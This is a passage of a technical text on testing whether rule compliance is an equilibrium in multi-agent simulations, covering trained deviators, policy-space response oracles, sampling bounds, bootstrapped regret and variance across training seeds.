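The missing strategy, C33, was a compliant one rather than a violation. It gave clients a better way to comply, which displaced the old equilibrium, and in the new one the roots and servers did better by defecting. An analyst who stopped one round earlier would have reported that every type of node except ISPs complies. The later result may not be final either, because C33 was added in the last round and no further search tested the new equilibrium.

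The servers' defection in that equilibrium also depends on how the researchers labelled strategies. The servers' strategy, N4, adjusts reputations in response to reports and acts on them, but by less than the somewhat arbitrary amount the researchers required of a compliant strategy. A server earned only 22 more with N4 than with C23, a compliant alternative. That is less than 0.003 per cent of a typical server's payoff, and less than the regret of 70 that the search tolerated. By contrast, a client would have lost 1,275 by switching to the best defective strategy. The evidence that clients comply is therefore much stronger than the evidence that servers don't, but labelling each strategy as compliant or defective hides this difference.

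### Violations by one node alone

Even when the matrix includes a violation, it may not show whether one agent would gain by committing it alone. Wellman and colleagues made the game small enough to analyze by using hierarchical reduction, which makes a whole block of nodes change strategy together. In the first network, each of three client players stands for 1,617 clients, and a single player stands for all 49 servers, so the matrix doesn't show what one server earns if it alone stops following the protocol.

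The difference matters because some of the benefits of complying go to other nodes. A server that stops passing on reports still receives reports from the other 48, but if all 49 stop, each loses that information. Treating the servers as one player leaves out this opportunity to free-ride, so it probably overstates their incentive to comply. The second network has two server players, but each still stands for nine servers.

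The size of the error depends on how much of the benefit is private. A server that drops suspicious connections protects itself whatever other servers do, which may be why compliance was most consistent among nodes under attack. Passing on reports mainly helps others, and a study could test reporting separately by simulating a single server that still drops suspicious connections but reports nothing.

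### Training a deviator

A search over settings can find only strategies that the settings can express, but reinforcement learning can search more widely. If the analyst freezes every policy except one player's, that player faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem, with the other players as part of its environment. The analyst trains a new policy for that player and compares its payoff with the player's payoff in the original profile. The gain is a lower bound on the profile's regret.

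Wright used this method to test equilibria in a simulated continuous double auction, the mechanism most stock exchanges use, in which traders can post offers to buy or sell at any time. The market has 16 traders and a market maker. The traders use versions of a simple strategy called Zero Intelligence. Each time a trader arrives, the simulator assigns it to buy or sell, and the trader demands a random profit between a fixed minimum and maximum. It settles for less only if it can get a set fraction of that profit immediately.

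Wright chose ten versions of this strategy and formed 101 sets from them, ranging from single strategies to all ten. He solved the empirical game for each set, which gave 20 distinct profiles. He then used Q-learning to train one trader against each profile over a million simulated markets. Q-learning estimates the reward each action leads to in each situation and comes to favour the action with the highest estimate. The trader distinguished 54 situations, based on information such as the profit available from trading immediately, and chose one of the ten original strategies in each.

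It found a profitable deviation from each of the 20 profiles. In one equilibrium of the full ten-strategy game, traders earned 461.8 on average, and a trader would not have earned more by switching to any of the other nine strategies. The learned policy earned 468.1, about 1.4 per cent more. Its advantage came only from switching among strategies already in the matrix, depending on the state of the market.

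The same could happen with compliance. Suppose a matrix contains two strategies for a boat, always keeping the quota and always breaking it, and other boats report any violation they see. Always breaking the quota might be unprofitable because of the penalty. Breaking it only when no other boat is nearby might be profitable, but the matrix wouldn't show this because it has no row for that strategy.

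In Wright's market, adding strategies to the matrix reduced the average gain from a learned deviation. The average was 4.4 for sets of eight strategies and 4.7 for the full set, a difference that may be noise. But deviating from any equilibrium still gained at least 3.0. Wright concludes that Zero Intelligence is a reasonable model of traders if the analyst calibrates it to the market, since a badly chosen version loses far more than these amounts.

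Those gains may also understate the true regret. The learner had no memory of earlier events and only a coarse view of the current ones. Giving it a finer view made the results worse, because it then had fewer examples of each situation to learn from. In a few cases the learner did worse than the best of the ten fixed strategies, even though it could have matched that strategy by choosing it in every situation. An analyst testing compliance should therefore simulate all the known violations and also train a deviator.

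### When a failed search means something

Failing to find a deviation is informative only if the same method succeeds when there is one to find. Wright (2016), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, included such a check in an earlier study of a similar market with 25 traders. He trained learners against an equilibrium in each of three versions of the market, and then against an arbitrary mixture of strategies in each. These are the results for Q-learning, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

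| What the other traders play | Payoff in that profile | Payoff to the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, version 1 | 63.74 | 65.55 ± 2.6 |
| Equilibrium, version 2 | 426.65 | 422.70 ± 21 |
| Equilibrium, version 3 | 231.88 | 242.24 ± 13 |
| Arbitrary mixture, version 1 | 54.68 | 61.11 ± 2.7 |
| Arbitrary mixture, version 2 | 431.71 | 471.85 ± 21 |
| Arbitrary mixture, version 3 | 193.53 | 231.88 ± 13 |

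The learner gained between 9 and 20 per cent against the arbitrary mixtures, but nothing that Wright could distinguish from noise against the equilibria. Policies that looked better at first were no better when he simulated them again. He took this as evidence that the equilibria had low regret even in the learner's larger strategy space.

However, the intervals in the first three rows extend 4 to 6 per cent either side of the learner's payoff, so a gain of 1.4 per cent, like the one in the 2019 market, would not have shown up. The earlier study therefore makes large gains unlikely but doesn't show that the profiles were equilibria. Both halves of the study are consistent with learned policies having a small advantage in all of these markets.

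Wright also let the learner choose whether to buy or sell, while a coin flip still decided for the other traders. In the first version of the market, this nearly doubled the learner's payoff, from 63.74 to 117.90. Wright notes that this was an unfair advantage, because the simulator did not let the other traders choose. Similarly, in a test of compliance, if the deviating boat can see the whole lake and the others can see only what is near them, its profit may come from seeing more rather than from breaking the quota.

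A compliance test can include its own version of Wright's check. In the two-boat lake, a boat that breaks the quota alone gains only if there is no penalty, so the analyst can first train a deviator with the penalty switched off. If the deviator still fails to learn to break the quota, its compliance with the penalty switched on is no evidence that the penalty works. Such failures do happen, as Yasir and colleagues had agents that learned to hunt stags only with extra help.

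### Exact best responses

In small environments, an analyst can calculate a best response and avoid training altogether. This works if the other players' frozen policies depend only on a manageable number of situations. Write $r(x,a)$ for the deviator's expected reward from action $a$ in situation $x$, and $P(x'\mid x,a)$ for the probability that situation $x'$ comes next. Both already include the other players' behaviour. The most that the deviator can earn from $x$ onwards is then

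$$V(x)=\max_a\Big[r(x,a)+\gamma\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\,V(x')\Big],$$

and a standard algorithm can solve these equations for all the situations at once.

Two boats, A and B, fish season after season with no penalty for breaking the quota. Boat A complies until B breaks the quota, then breaks it every season afterwards. Boat B has a discount factor of 0.9 per season. If B has already broken the quota, its best option is to keep breaking it, which yields 6 tons a season and is worth $6/(1-0.9)=60$. If B hasn't broken it, complying forever is worth $10/(1-0.9)=100$, while breaking the quota now is worth $12+0.9\times 60=66$, so complying is a best response.

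The result covers every policy the deviator could use, including one that complies for 20 seasons before its first violation. If the opponent's policy is exactly as described, no profitable deviation is missing from the matrix. If both boats use that policy, the same calculation applies to each, so the profile is an equilibrium of the underlying game.

The method can handle somewhat larger problems. If two sellers each choose among 15 prices and respond only to the last pair of prices, there are 225 situations. But when agents' neural networks respond to the positions of apples and other agents on a grid, there are usually far too many situations, so an analyst has to settle for training a deviator.

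In games such as two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the corresponding measure is called exploitability. It is the amount by which a best-responding opponent can push a policy's payoff below what an equilibrium policy would guarantee. A policy can do well against every opponent in a test pool and still be highly exploitable. If a rock-paper-scissors pool contains only players who favour scissors, always playing rock does well against all of them but loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper. If the analyst trains the opponent instead of calculating the best response exactly, the measured exploitability is again a lower bound.

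### Policy-space response oracles

When a trained deviator gains, the original profile is not an equilibrium, and the analyst has to look for another one. In 2009, Schvartzman and Wellman did this in a simulated market by using Q-learning to find a better trading strategy, adding it to the empirical game, solving the game again, and repeating. According to the survey by Wellman and colleagues, Lanctot and colleagues generalised this method in 2017 as policy-space response oracles (PSRO), using deep reinforcement learning to train the new policies. An "oracle" here is any procedure that finds a good response to the other players.

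In its basic form, PSRO works like this:

1. Give each player one initial policy and simulate the resulting profile.
2. Find an equilibrium of the current empirical game.
3. For each player, train a new policy against the other players' equilibrium strategies. If these are mixed, draw the opponents' policies afresh for each training episode.
4. Add the new policies to the game, simulate the new profiles, and return to step 2.

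The process stops when the new policies gain less than a chosen threshold or when the computing budget runs out. If the oracle always finds an exact best response and every response is already in the game, the current profile is an equilibrium of the underlying game, but this isn't guaranteed with a trained oracle because it may not find an exact best response.

The three-strategy game from the discussion of replicator dynamics is an example. A boat can comply and watch for violations, comply without watching, or defect. If the game starts with only the second strategy, both boats comply and earn 10 tons each, but the best response is to defect and earn 12. Once defection is added, it earns more whatever the other boat does, so the new equilibrium is mutual defection, with 6 tons each. The best response to a defector is to comply and watch, which earns 7 tons, and adding that strategy completes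 the game.

| Strategies in the game | Equilibrium | Probability that a boat complies | Regret in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply without watching | Both comply | 100% | 2 |
| Comply without watching, defect | Both defect | 0% | 1 |
| All three | A mixture of all three | 75% | 0 |

An analyst who stopped after the first new strategy would have reported that nobody complies in equilibrium. As in the third routing network, that conclusion would have held only because a compliant strategy was still missing from the matrix.

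Regret falls in every round of this example, but it can also rise. The survey gives a two-player game with four strategies in which the equilibria of successive empirical games have regrets of 3, 4 and 5 before the last strategy brings regret to zero. This doesn't contradict the inequality at the start of this section, because the inequality compares the regret of one fixed profile in two games, while in PSRO the profile changes from round to round. Regret partway through a search is therefore a poor guide to how much further the search has to go.

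### Choosing whom to train against

A policy trained only against the current equilibrium may do badly against anything else. Lanctot and colleagues saw this as overfitting and allowed other training targets. The learner can train against all the policies found so far with equal probability, or against an equilibrium adjusted so that every earlier policy keeps at least a small probability. That exposes the learner to more kinds of opponents and makes it less likely to discard what earlier policies had learned. Wellman and colleagues report that no target is known to be best for all games. In one auction study they cite, even adding random strategies sped up the search substantially.

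Whether universal compliance is an equilibrium depends on what a deviator can earn when everyone else complies. A deviator trained against a mixture with many defectors may never learn to exploit a population that keeps the rule. An analyst who uses a broad mixture as the training target should therefore also train at least one deviator against universal compliance.

PSRO also searches for high-payoff policies without regard to the rule, so somebody has to label each new policy as compliant or not afterwards. An analyst could combine it with the two-way search from the routing study by training two responses for each player in every round, one under the rule and one free of it. That would roughly double the amount of training, but a good compliant strategy would be less likely to stay missing from the matrix. Changing the training reward can also steer the search. The survey cites Wang and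 Wellman (2024), who directed PSRO towards equilibria with desired qualities by training for something other than a player's own payoff.

### Applications, and the untested last round

Network defence is a natural application because attackers adapt. In his thesis, Wright alternated deep reinforcement learning with game solving over dozens of rounds to find strategies for an attacker and a defender of a computer network. These strategies were more stable than those from earlier work. The survey also mentions a 2024 study in which Hutchins and colleagues used empirical game-theoretic analysis to rank network defence strategies. Such a ranking has the same weakness as a compliance matrix, since a defence that ranks first against every attack in the game may still fail against one that was left out.

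In *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents*, Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2024) applied PSRO to a simulated economy. Households decide how much to work and consume, firms set wages and prices, a central bank sets the interest rate, and a government sets taxes. Dwarakanath et al. compared the resulting policies with those of agents that had learned simultaneously and independently. To measure regret, they pooled the policies from both methods, calculated how much each agent could gain by switching alone to another policy in the pool, and added up the gains. The PSRO policies had the lower total regret.

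That comparison helps evaluate the two methods, but it doesn't show how close either one came to an equilibrium of the underlying game, because the pool contains only policies the two methods had already produced. In the algorithm that Dwarakanath and colleagues describe, each new policy trains against the equilibrium from the previous round. After the last round, the algorithm solves the game once more and returns a new equilibrium, which no policy has trained against. The analyst can test this final profile by freezing it and training one more deviator for each type of player. If any deviator gains, the profile was not an equilibrium. If none does, the analyst can report how much the deviators gained in a control case where a profitable violation was known to exist.

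## How many simulated episodes does a payoff comparison need?

An analyst can list violations by hand or train a deviator to find them, but either test then compares two average returns. Even after the analyst has trained and frozen all the policies, so that each strategy is a fixed policy, returns vary between episodes, for example because new apple trees appear in random places. If a player's return has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across episodes, its average over $m$ episodes has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. The difference between two independent averages of this kind has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$, so halving this error takes four times as many episodes.

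Sun and colleagues averaged each payoff in their boycott matrix over 100 episodes. They don't report how much returns varied, but if the standard deviation was 50 apples, the difference between two payoffs would have a standard error of 7.1. The gap of 247.1 apples that makes mutual compliance an equilibrium would be 35 times that standard error, but the gap of 5.3 that makes it the *only* equilibrium would be smaller than one standard error. Establishing the smaller gap at the usual 95 per cent level with 100 episodes would require a standard deviation below about 19 apples, or 3 per cent of the average return.

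These formulas treat each episode as one independent observation. The 1,000 steps within an episode don't count separately, because a tree that dies early affects every later harvest. Episodes aren't independent either if agents remember earlier ones, as the language models in the scam-baiting study did. Even many episodes describe only one set of trained agents, and another training run might produce agents with different payoffs.

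### Spurious equilibria

A spurious equilibrium is a profile that passes the deviation test in the empirical game but would fail it with exact payoffs. In the three-bidder auction, a bidder gains only 0.1 by switching to 0.3 while the others stay at 0.5. If a new batch of simulations produced a small loss instead, the profile where everyone uses 0.5 would become an equilibrium of the empirical game, even if the exact payoffs favour switching.

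Noise can also hide a real equilibrium, and the risk grows as the analyst adds violations to the matrix. If compliance is an equilibrium and each of 20 violations independently has a 5 per cent chance of looking profitable by luck, at least one will look profitable 64 per cent of the time. An analyst who tests many violations should therefore simulate the best one again with fresh episodes before concluding that it is profitable, as Wright did with his learned trading policies.

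Wellman and colleagues use 100 random auction games to illustrate the problem. Each has three players, four items and three strategies (bidding 0, 0.5 or 1 times an item's value), which makes 27 pure profiles. They estimated each game from 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 samples per profile, and counted a profile as an approximate equilibrium if its regret was within a tolerance based on the number of samples. They used 10,000 samples to find out which equilibria were real. At 100 samples many of the equilibria were spurious, and the number of spurious equilibria fell steadily as the samples increased. Part of that fall comes from the tolerance, which has to be larger when there are few samples so that it doesn't exclude real equilibria.

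Running more episodes can't resolve an exact tie. In the two-boat lake with a forfeit of 2 tons, a lone defector earns exactly what it would earn by complying, so the estimated gain from defecting will be positive about half the time, however many episodes the analyst runs. Sampling can only show that any gain is very small.

### From payoff errors to equilibria

The true game has the same strategies as the empirical game, but with exact payoffs. It is usually smaller than the underlying game because it omits every strategy that the analyst left out. If every estimated payoff is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, then every equilibrium of the true game is a $2\epsilon$-equilibrium of the empirical game, and every $2\epsilon$-equilibrium of the empirical game is a $4\epsilon$-equilibrium of the true game.

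To see why, take a profile $s$ and the profile $s'$ that results when one player deviates. Write $u$ for that player's true payoff and $\hat u$ for the estimate. The estimated gain from deviating is largest when the estimate for $s'$ is too high by $\epsilon$ and the estimate for $s$ is too low by $\epsilon$:

$$\hat u(s')-\hat u(s)\;\le\;\big(u(s')+\epsilon\big)-\big(u(s)-\epsilon\big)\;=\;u(s')-u(s)+2\epsilon .$$

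If $s$ is an equilibrium of the true game, $u(s')-u(s)$ is at most zero, so the estimated gain is at most $2\epsilon$. Likewise, if the estimated gain is at most $2\epsilon$, the true gain is at most $4\epsilon$. The same bounds hold for mixed profiles because their payoffs are weighted averages of the payoffs in the matrix.

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) showed that an equilibrium of the estimated game is an approximate equilibrium of the true game, and worked out how many samples are needed for a given accuracy. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proved both this and the converse, that an equilibrium of the true game is an approximate equilibrium of the estimated game.

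If every violation in the matrix has an estimated payoff more than $2\epsilon$ below that of complying, compliance is a strict equilibrium of the true game. If some violation has an estimated payoff more than $2\epsilon$ above that of complying, compliance is not an equilibrium. Otherwise, the data don't settle the question. In the lake where a lone defector earns 9 tons and a complier 10, the analyst needs to estimate every payoff to within half a ton.

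### The two gaps in the boycott matrix

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of episodes that guarantees a chosen accuracy. Let $c$ be the payoff range, meaning the difference between the highest and lowest return that an episode can produce. The average of $m$ independent episodes misses the true payoff by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2/c^2}$. If the analyst estimates $G$ payoffs, the chance that at least one misses by that much is at most $G$ times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

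$$m\;\ge\;\frac{c^2\,\ln(2G/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

The matrix with the boycott has four different payoffs (728.1, 481.0, 683.1 and 677.8), so $G=4$. To confirm a gap between two payoffs, the analyst must estimate each to within half the gap. With $\delta=0.05$ and an assumed range of 1,000 apples, the formula gives about 170 episodes per cell for the gap of 247.1 ($\epsilon=123.55$) and about 361,000 for the gap of 5.3 ($\epsilon=2.65$). The second gap is 47 times smaller, so confirming it takes about 2,200 times as many episodes. The 361,000 episodes per cell are 12 times the 30,000 that Sun and colleagues used to train the agents.

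The range of 1,000 is an assumption, because Sun and colleagues don't report one. It may be too low, since the lone defector in their five-agent game averaged 1,063.3 apples. If an agent could take five apples at every step, the range would be 5,000, and both episode counts would be 25 times larger, at about 4,200 and 9 million.

However, Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it has to cover the worst possible distribution of returns. With a range of 1,000, the worst case is an agent that gathers no apples in half its episodes and 1,000 in the rest. Even then, the standard error of a difference after 100 episodes would be about 71 apples, and the larger gap, 247.1 apples, is 3.5 times that. Sun and colleagues ran too few episodes (100) for Hoeffding's guarantee, but noise between episodes is very unlikely to explain that gap.

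An analyst may not need to determine the sign of the smaller gap. Even if defecting next to another defector earned 50 more apples than complying, compliance would still spread from most starting points among the two free agents. Ruling out an advantage of more than 50 apples takes about 3,300 episodes per cell, instead of the 361,000 needed to determine the sign.

The number of payoffs matters much less than the size of the gap, because $G$ appears inside a logarithm. Going from four payoffs to 4,000 multiplies the episodes per cell by only 2.4, though there are also far more cells to simulate. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues also derived a bound based on Rademacher averages, which limits the error in all the payoffs at once. They calculate that at $\delta=0.1$ this bound can be tighter than Hoeffding's only in games with at least 50 million payoffs.

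### Using the variance

*Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) points out that Hoeffding's inequality assumes the largest variance the range allows, $c^2/4$. If the analyst knows that the variance of every payoff is at most $v$, Bennett's inequality gives

$$m\;\ge\;2\ln\frac{2G}{\delta}\,\Big(\frac{c}{3\epsilon}+\frac{v}{\epsilon^2}\Big).$$

The range now matters less, because it is divided by $\epsilon$ and no longer by $\epsilon^2$. For the boycott matrix, with the same assumed range of 1,000, the two inequalities give these numbers of episodes per cell:

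| Bound | Gap of 247.1 | Gap of 5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 170 | 361,000 |
| Bennett, standard deviation 500 | 190 | 363,000 |
| Bennett, standard deviation 100 | 34 | 15,700 |
| Bennett, standard deviation 50 | 29 | 4,900 |

The range allows a standard deviation of at most 500, and at that value Bennett's inequality needs slightly more episodes than Hoeffding's. With a standard deviation of 50, Bennett's needs about 74 times fewer episodes for the smaller gap. Wellman and colleagues similarly found that, in four bidding games, Bennett's bound did much better when the variance was low and only slightly worse when it was high.

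In practice, nobody knows the variance of a simulator's payoffs in advance. An empirical version of Bennett's inequality uses the sample variance and adds an allowance for the error in that estimate.

### Getting more from each episode

An analyst can also reduce the noise itself by using control variates, a method that corrects an average for luck the analyst can measure. Suppose a boat's catch rises by half a ton for every extra ton of fish at the start of the season. The simulator draws that starting stock from a distribution with a mean of 100 tons, but the stock averaged 104 tons in the sampled seasons. The analyst subtracts 2 tons from the boat's average catch to correct for the 4 extra tons of stock.

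Wellman and colleagues used control variates in 2005 to study a simulated supply chain in which computer manufacturers compete for parts and customers. Each sample took seven hours of processor time, and random swings in consumer demand caused much of the noise. Correcting for demand reduced the simulation needed by up to 50 per cent. A control variate with correlation $\rho$ to the payoff reduces the variance by a fraction $\rho^2$, so halving the simulation requires a correlation of about 0.7.

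Common random numbers can reduce the variance of the estimated payoff difference. The analyst runs the compliant and the defective policy through the same random events, such as the same sequence of tree locations, and averages the difference between the two returns in each pair of episodes. If both returns have standard deviation $\sigma$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. With a correlation of 0.9, the analyst needs a tenth as many episodes as with independent draws for the same precision.

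The correlation may be much lower in the apple game. Taking an extra apple early can kill a tree, and from then on the two simulations have trees in different places at different times. Using the same random seed for both does little to raise the correlation unless the simulator is written so that, for example, the fortieth new tree always appears in the same place.

Sharing random events between cells doesn't invalidate the Hoeffding calculation. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues give the example of a game where the weather affects everyone's payoffs. Their bound allows this dependence between payoffs as long as the weather is independent across samples. The earlier bound by Tuyls and colleagues assumed that the payoffs were independent.

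### Bootstrapping the regret

Once the simulations have run, the spread of the recorded returns gives a more specific estimate of the error. Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman (2014), in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, proposed a procedure based on resampling:

1. For each payoff with $m$ recorded returns, draw $m$ of them at random with replacement and average them. This gives a new payoff matrix.
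2. Calculate the regret of the original profile in the new matrix.
3. Repeat this many times. The 95th percentile of the results is an approximate upper limit on the profile's true regret, with 95 per cent confidence.

If the cells share random events, the analyst should draw the same episode numbers in every cell to preserve the correlation.

Wellman and colleagues demonstrate this with an auction small enough to solve exactly. Two bidders compete for two items, each using strategy 0.3 or 0.7, and the analyst has 20 samples per cell. Bennett's inequality guarantees in advance, with 95 per cent probability, that every estimated payoff is within about 5.63 of its true value. The regret of an empirical equilibrium could then be as high as twice that, or 11.3, and a bound that loose isn't useful. The empirical game has a symmetric equilibrium in which each bidder uses 0.3 with probability 0.35.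 In 50 resampled matrices, this profile had a median regret of 0.16 and a 95th percentile of 0.72, compared with a true regret of 0.01.

That was a lucky sample, since 0.01 is at the very bottom of the bootstrap distribution. Wiedenbeck and colleagues tested the method more broadly by generating 1,000 random games for each of several settings and adding noise to the known payoffs. If the method works, the true regret should fall below the bootstrap's 95th percentile 95 per cent of the time. It did so 92 to 97 per cent of the time in their reported results for 10 or 100 samples per payoff. The method was less reliable with very few samples. In a simulated credit network, the bootstrap distribution matched the true regrets less well at percentiles other than the 95th.

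The bootstrap can't account for events that never occurred in the sample. Suppose a violation earns a boat 9 tons in most seasons, compared with 10 for complying, but brings in an extra 2,000 tons in one season out of 1,000. It earns 11 tons on average, so compliance is not an equilibrium. But 100 simulated seasons have a 90 per cent chance of missing the extra catch, and if they do, resampling can't produce it. Hoeffding's inequality would require far more episodes, provided the analyst knew that such a large catch was possible.

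For a compliance test, bootstrapping the margin is often more informative than bootstrapping the regret, because regret is zero whenever complying is better, whether by 5 apples or 250. In the boycott matrix, if returns had a standard deviation of 50 apples, complying would be better in nearly every resample when the other agent complies. When the other agent defects, defecting would be better in about 23 per cent of resamples. These figures come from a normal approximation, because a bootstrap needs the returns from individual episodes and Sun and colleagues published only the averages.

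### When to stop sampling

An analyst who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as compliance passes will report too many spurious equilibria, because each check is another chance for noise to produce a false pass. One remedy is to divide the acceptable risk of a false pass among the checks, for example 2.5 per cent for the first and 1.25 per cent for the second, halving each time so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent.

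Wiedenbeck and colleagues tried a simpler rule for testing a particular profile. The analyst keeps sampling until the bootstrap interval for the profile's regret lies entirely above or below the chosen tolerance. The rule does not formally correct for repeated checks, but it classified 92 to 99.5 per cent of profiles correctly across their settings. It suits a compliance test because it samples only the profile being tested and the deviations from it.

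They also compared stopping rules for finding an equilibrium when the analyst has no candidate in mind. A common one is to stop once further sampling no longer changes the set of equilibria. In their noisiest random games, where payoffs ranged from 0 to 100, this rule used an average of 79 samples per profile and returned equilibria with an average true regret of 2.64. A rule based on bootstrap intervals used 94 samples and reduced the average regret to 0.93.

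Progressive sampling reduces simulation by running every profile a few times, calculating error bounds, and then running more episodes only where they are needed. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues proposed dropping profiles that are very unlikely to be equilibria. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) describes a method that drops a payoff once its variance and sample size show that the estimate is accurate enough. In the boycott matrix, the profile in which both free agents comply would need no more episodes once the larger gap was clear. The other two distinct profiles would still need hundreds of thousands under Hoeffding's bound, so the saving would be about a third.

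These methods can require too many episodes when the simulator is slow. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested them on two-player games with 21 strategies per player. Even with 20 times the simulation budget needed for one full pass over the matrix, progressive sampling dropped no payoffs. With 100 times that budget, it dropped 0.5 per cent of the payoffs in one game and 6.1 per cent in another. Lanier and colleagues instead simulate the cells that an equilibrium is most likely to depend on and train a model to predict the others. In a search that added strategies round by round, this left an average regret of 2.4 per cent of the payoff range in one of the games, compared with 9.1 per cent for minimum-regret-first search on the same budget.

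They justify leaving some payoffs inaccurate with a tighter version of the $2\epsilon$ bound for two-player games. The standard version uses the largest error anywhere in the matrix. Theirs weights each error by how often the opponent's equilibrium strategy leads to that cell, so errors in cells the opponent never reaches don't count. They tighten it further by counting only underestimates of a deviation's payoff and overestimates of the equilibrium payoff, since only these can hide a profitable deviation. Across 240 runs, this bound was on average a quarter of the standard one. Calculating it requires the true payoffs, so it shows how loose the standard bound is but can't certify a new result.

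The weighting simplifies the test of mutual compliance in the boycott matrix. If the other free agent always complies, only the payoffs 728.1 and 481.0 matter. With $G=2$, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 140 episodes per cell instead of 170.

Lanier and colleagues also give a certificate that an analyst can calculate without the true payoffs. It assigns the highest possible payoff to every deviation the analyst hasn't simulated. So to certify that mutual compliance has low regret, the analyst normally has to simulate every violation in the matrix against a complier, but can skip the cells where both players defect.

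## How much does the answer depend on the training seed?

Running more episodes with one trained group of agents gives more information about that group, but none about the groups that other training runs would produce. This matters when a strategy is a way of training, as in the boycott matrix, because the strategy's payoff is then an average over every group that the training could produce.

The training seed is the number that starts the training program's random number generator. It fixes the neural network's initial weights, the random actions that agents try, and often the order in which they meet situations. The same seed with the same software should reproduce the same policy. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, retrained six agents and got bit-for-bit identical weights. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) lists results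 for each seed, and a second machine reproduced them exactly. Such checks catch software errors, but they don't show what another seed would produce.

A different seed can lead to a very different policy because agents learn from the experience their own actions generate. An apple gatherer that happens to find a cluster of trees early gets practice at harvesting clusters, while one that doesn't may keep harvesting single trees. When several agents learn together, each of these accidents also changes what the others learn.

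Sometimes the seed determines which of several equally good outcomes agents learn. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two agents simultaneously choose one of three actions. They share a payoff of 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. Both ways of earning 2 are optimal and the game favours neither, so randomness in training determines which one a pair learns.

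### Two sources of variance

Write $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ for the standard deviation of the true average payoff from one training run to the next, and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ for the standard deviation of returns between episodes of the same trained group. If the analyst trains $K$ groups with different seeds and simulates $m$ episodes of each, the variance of the cell's average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar u)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{Km}.$$

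More episodes shrink only the second term. With a standard deviation of 40 apples between seeds and 100 between episodes, the standard error of a cell is:

| Training seeds | Episodes per seed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 41.2 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 13.0 |

Evaluating ten seeds for 10 episodes each takes as many episodes as evaluating one seed for 100, and the error is less than half as large, but it requires ten times as much training. If a training run uses as much compute as $T$ evaluation episodes, evaluating each run for about $(\sigma_{\text{ep}}/\sigma_{\text{seed}})\sqrt{T}$ episodes reaches a given accuracy with the least compute. In the apple game, where $T$ is 30,000, that would be about 430 episodes. Beyond that, extra compute is better used on another training run.

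A group of ten agents that learn together counts as one seed, not ten, because the agents have shaped one another's behaviour.

If Sun and colleagues trained only one group for each cell of the boycott matrix, and the standard deviations were 40 and 100, the difference between two cells would have a standard error of about 58 apples. The larger gap, 247.1 apples, would still be more than four times the standard error. Results would have to vary by about 89 apples between seeds before that gap fell within the usual 95 per cent margin. The smaller gap, 5.3 apples, would be about a tenth of the standard error.

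A standard formula gives the number of training runs per cell needed to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap $\delta$ at the 95 per cent level:

$$K\approx\frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2},\qquad V=2\Big(\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{m}\Big).$$

With 100 episodes per run, a gap of 50 apples takes 11 runs per cell and a gap of 5.3 takes about 950.

### How much seeds vary in practice

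Early experiments on multi-agent learning had no common standard for the number of runs. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2008) tabulated eight earlier papers on repeated games. The number of runs per game ranged from one to 3,333 and was unclear in two of the papers.

With neural networks, each run required much more computation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two influential warnings from that period. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues changed only the random seed and got learning curves that did not overlap. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues studied a set of Atari games on which researchers often used five runs per game. Comparing two five-run averages without error bars would make a useless change look beneficial about half the time by chance, since one of two equally good methods will usually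 score higher.

Reveron-Fonseca measured the variance from training seeds and the variance from evaluation separately. In his task, a single agent had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball on a small grid. He trained 30 agents with memory and 30 without, then tested each three more times on the same 64 maps. The agents with memory succeeded 84.0 per cent of the time and those without 58.9 per cent, with standard deviations between seeds of 8.7 and 8.2 percentage points. Only a quarter of the variance in the gap came from the randomness of a single evaluation. Detecting a gap of 5 percentage points would take 43 seeds with one evaluation each, or 36 with three.

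He used the same 30 seeds for both kinds of agent, hoping to cancel some of the noise. His figures imply that the gap had a standard deviation of about 12 points, which is what two unrelated sets of runs would give. Using the same training seed in two cells of a payoff matrix may therefore do nothing to reduce the noise.

Yes-or-no results were much less reliable. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, which required two consecutive scores above a threshold. When he replayed the saved agents with new random numbers, this result changed for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that acquired the task would take 93 seeds, compared with 11 for the same difference in success rates. The deviation test for compliance also applies a threshold, so an analyst should report the margin for each seed as well as the number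 of seeds that pass.

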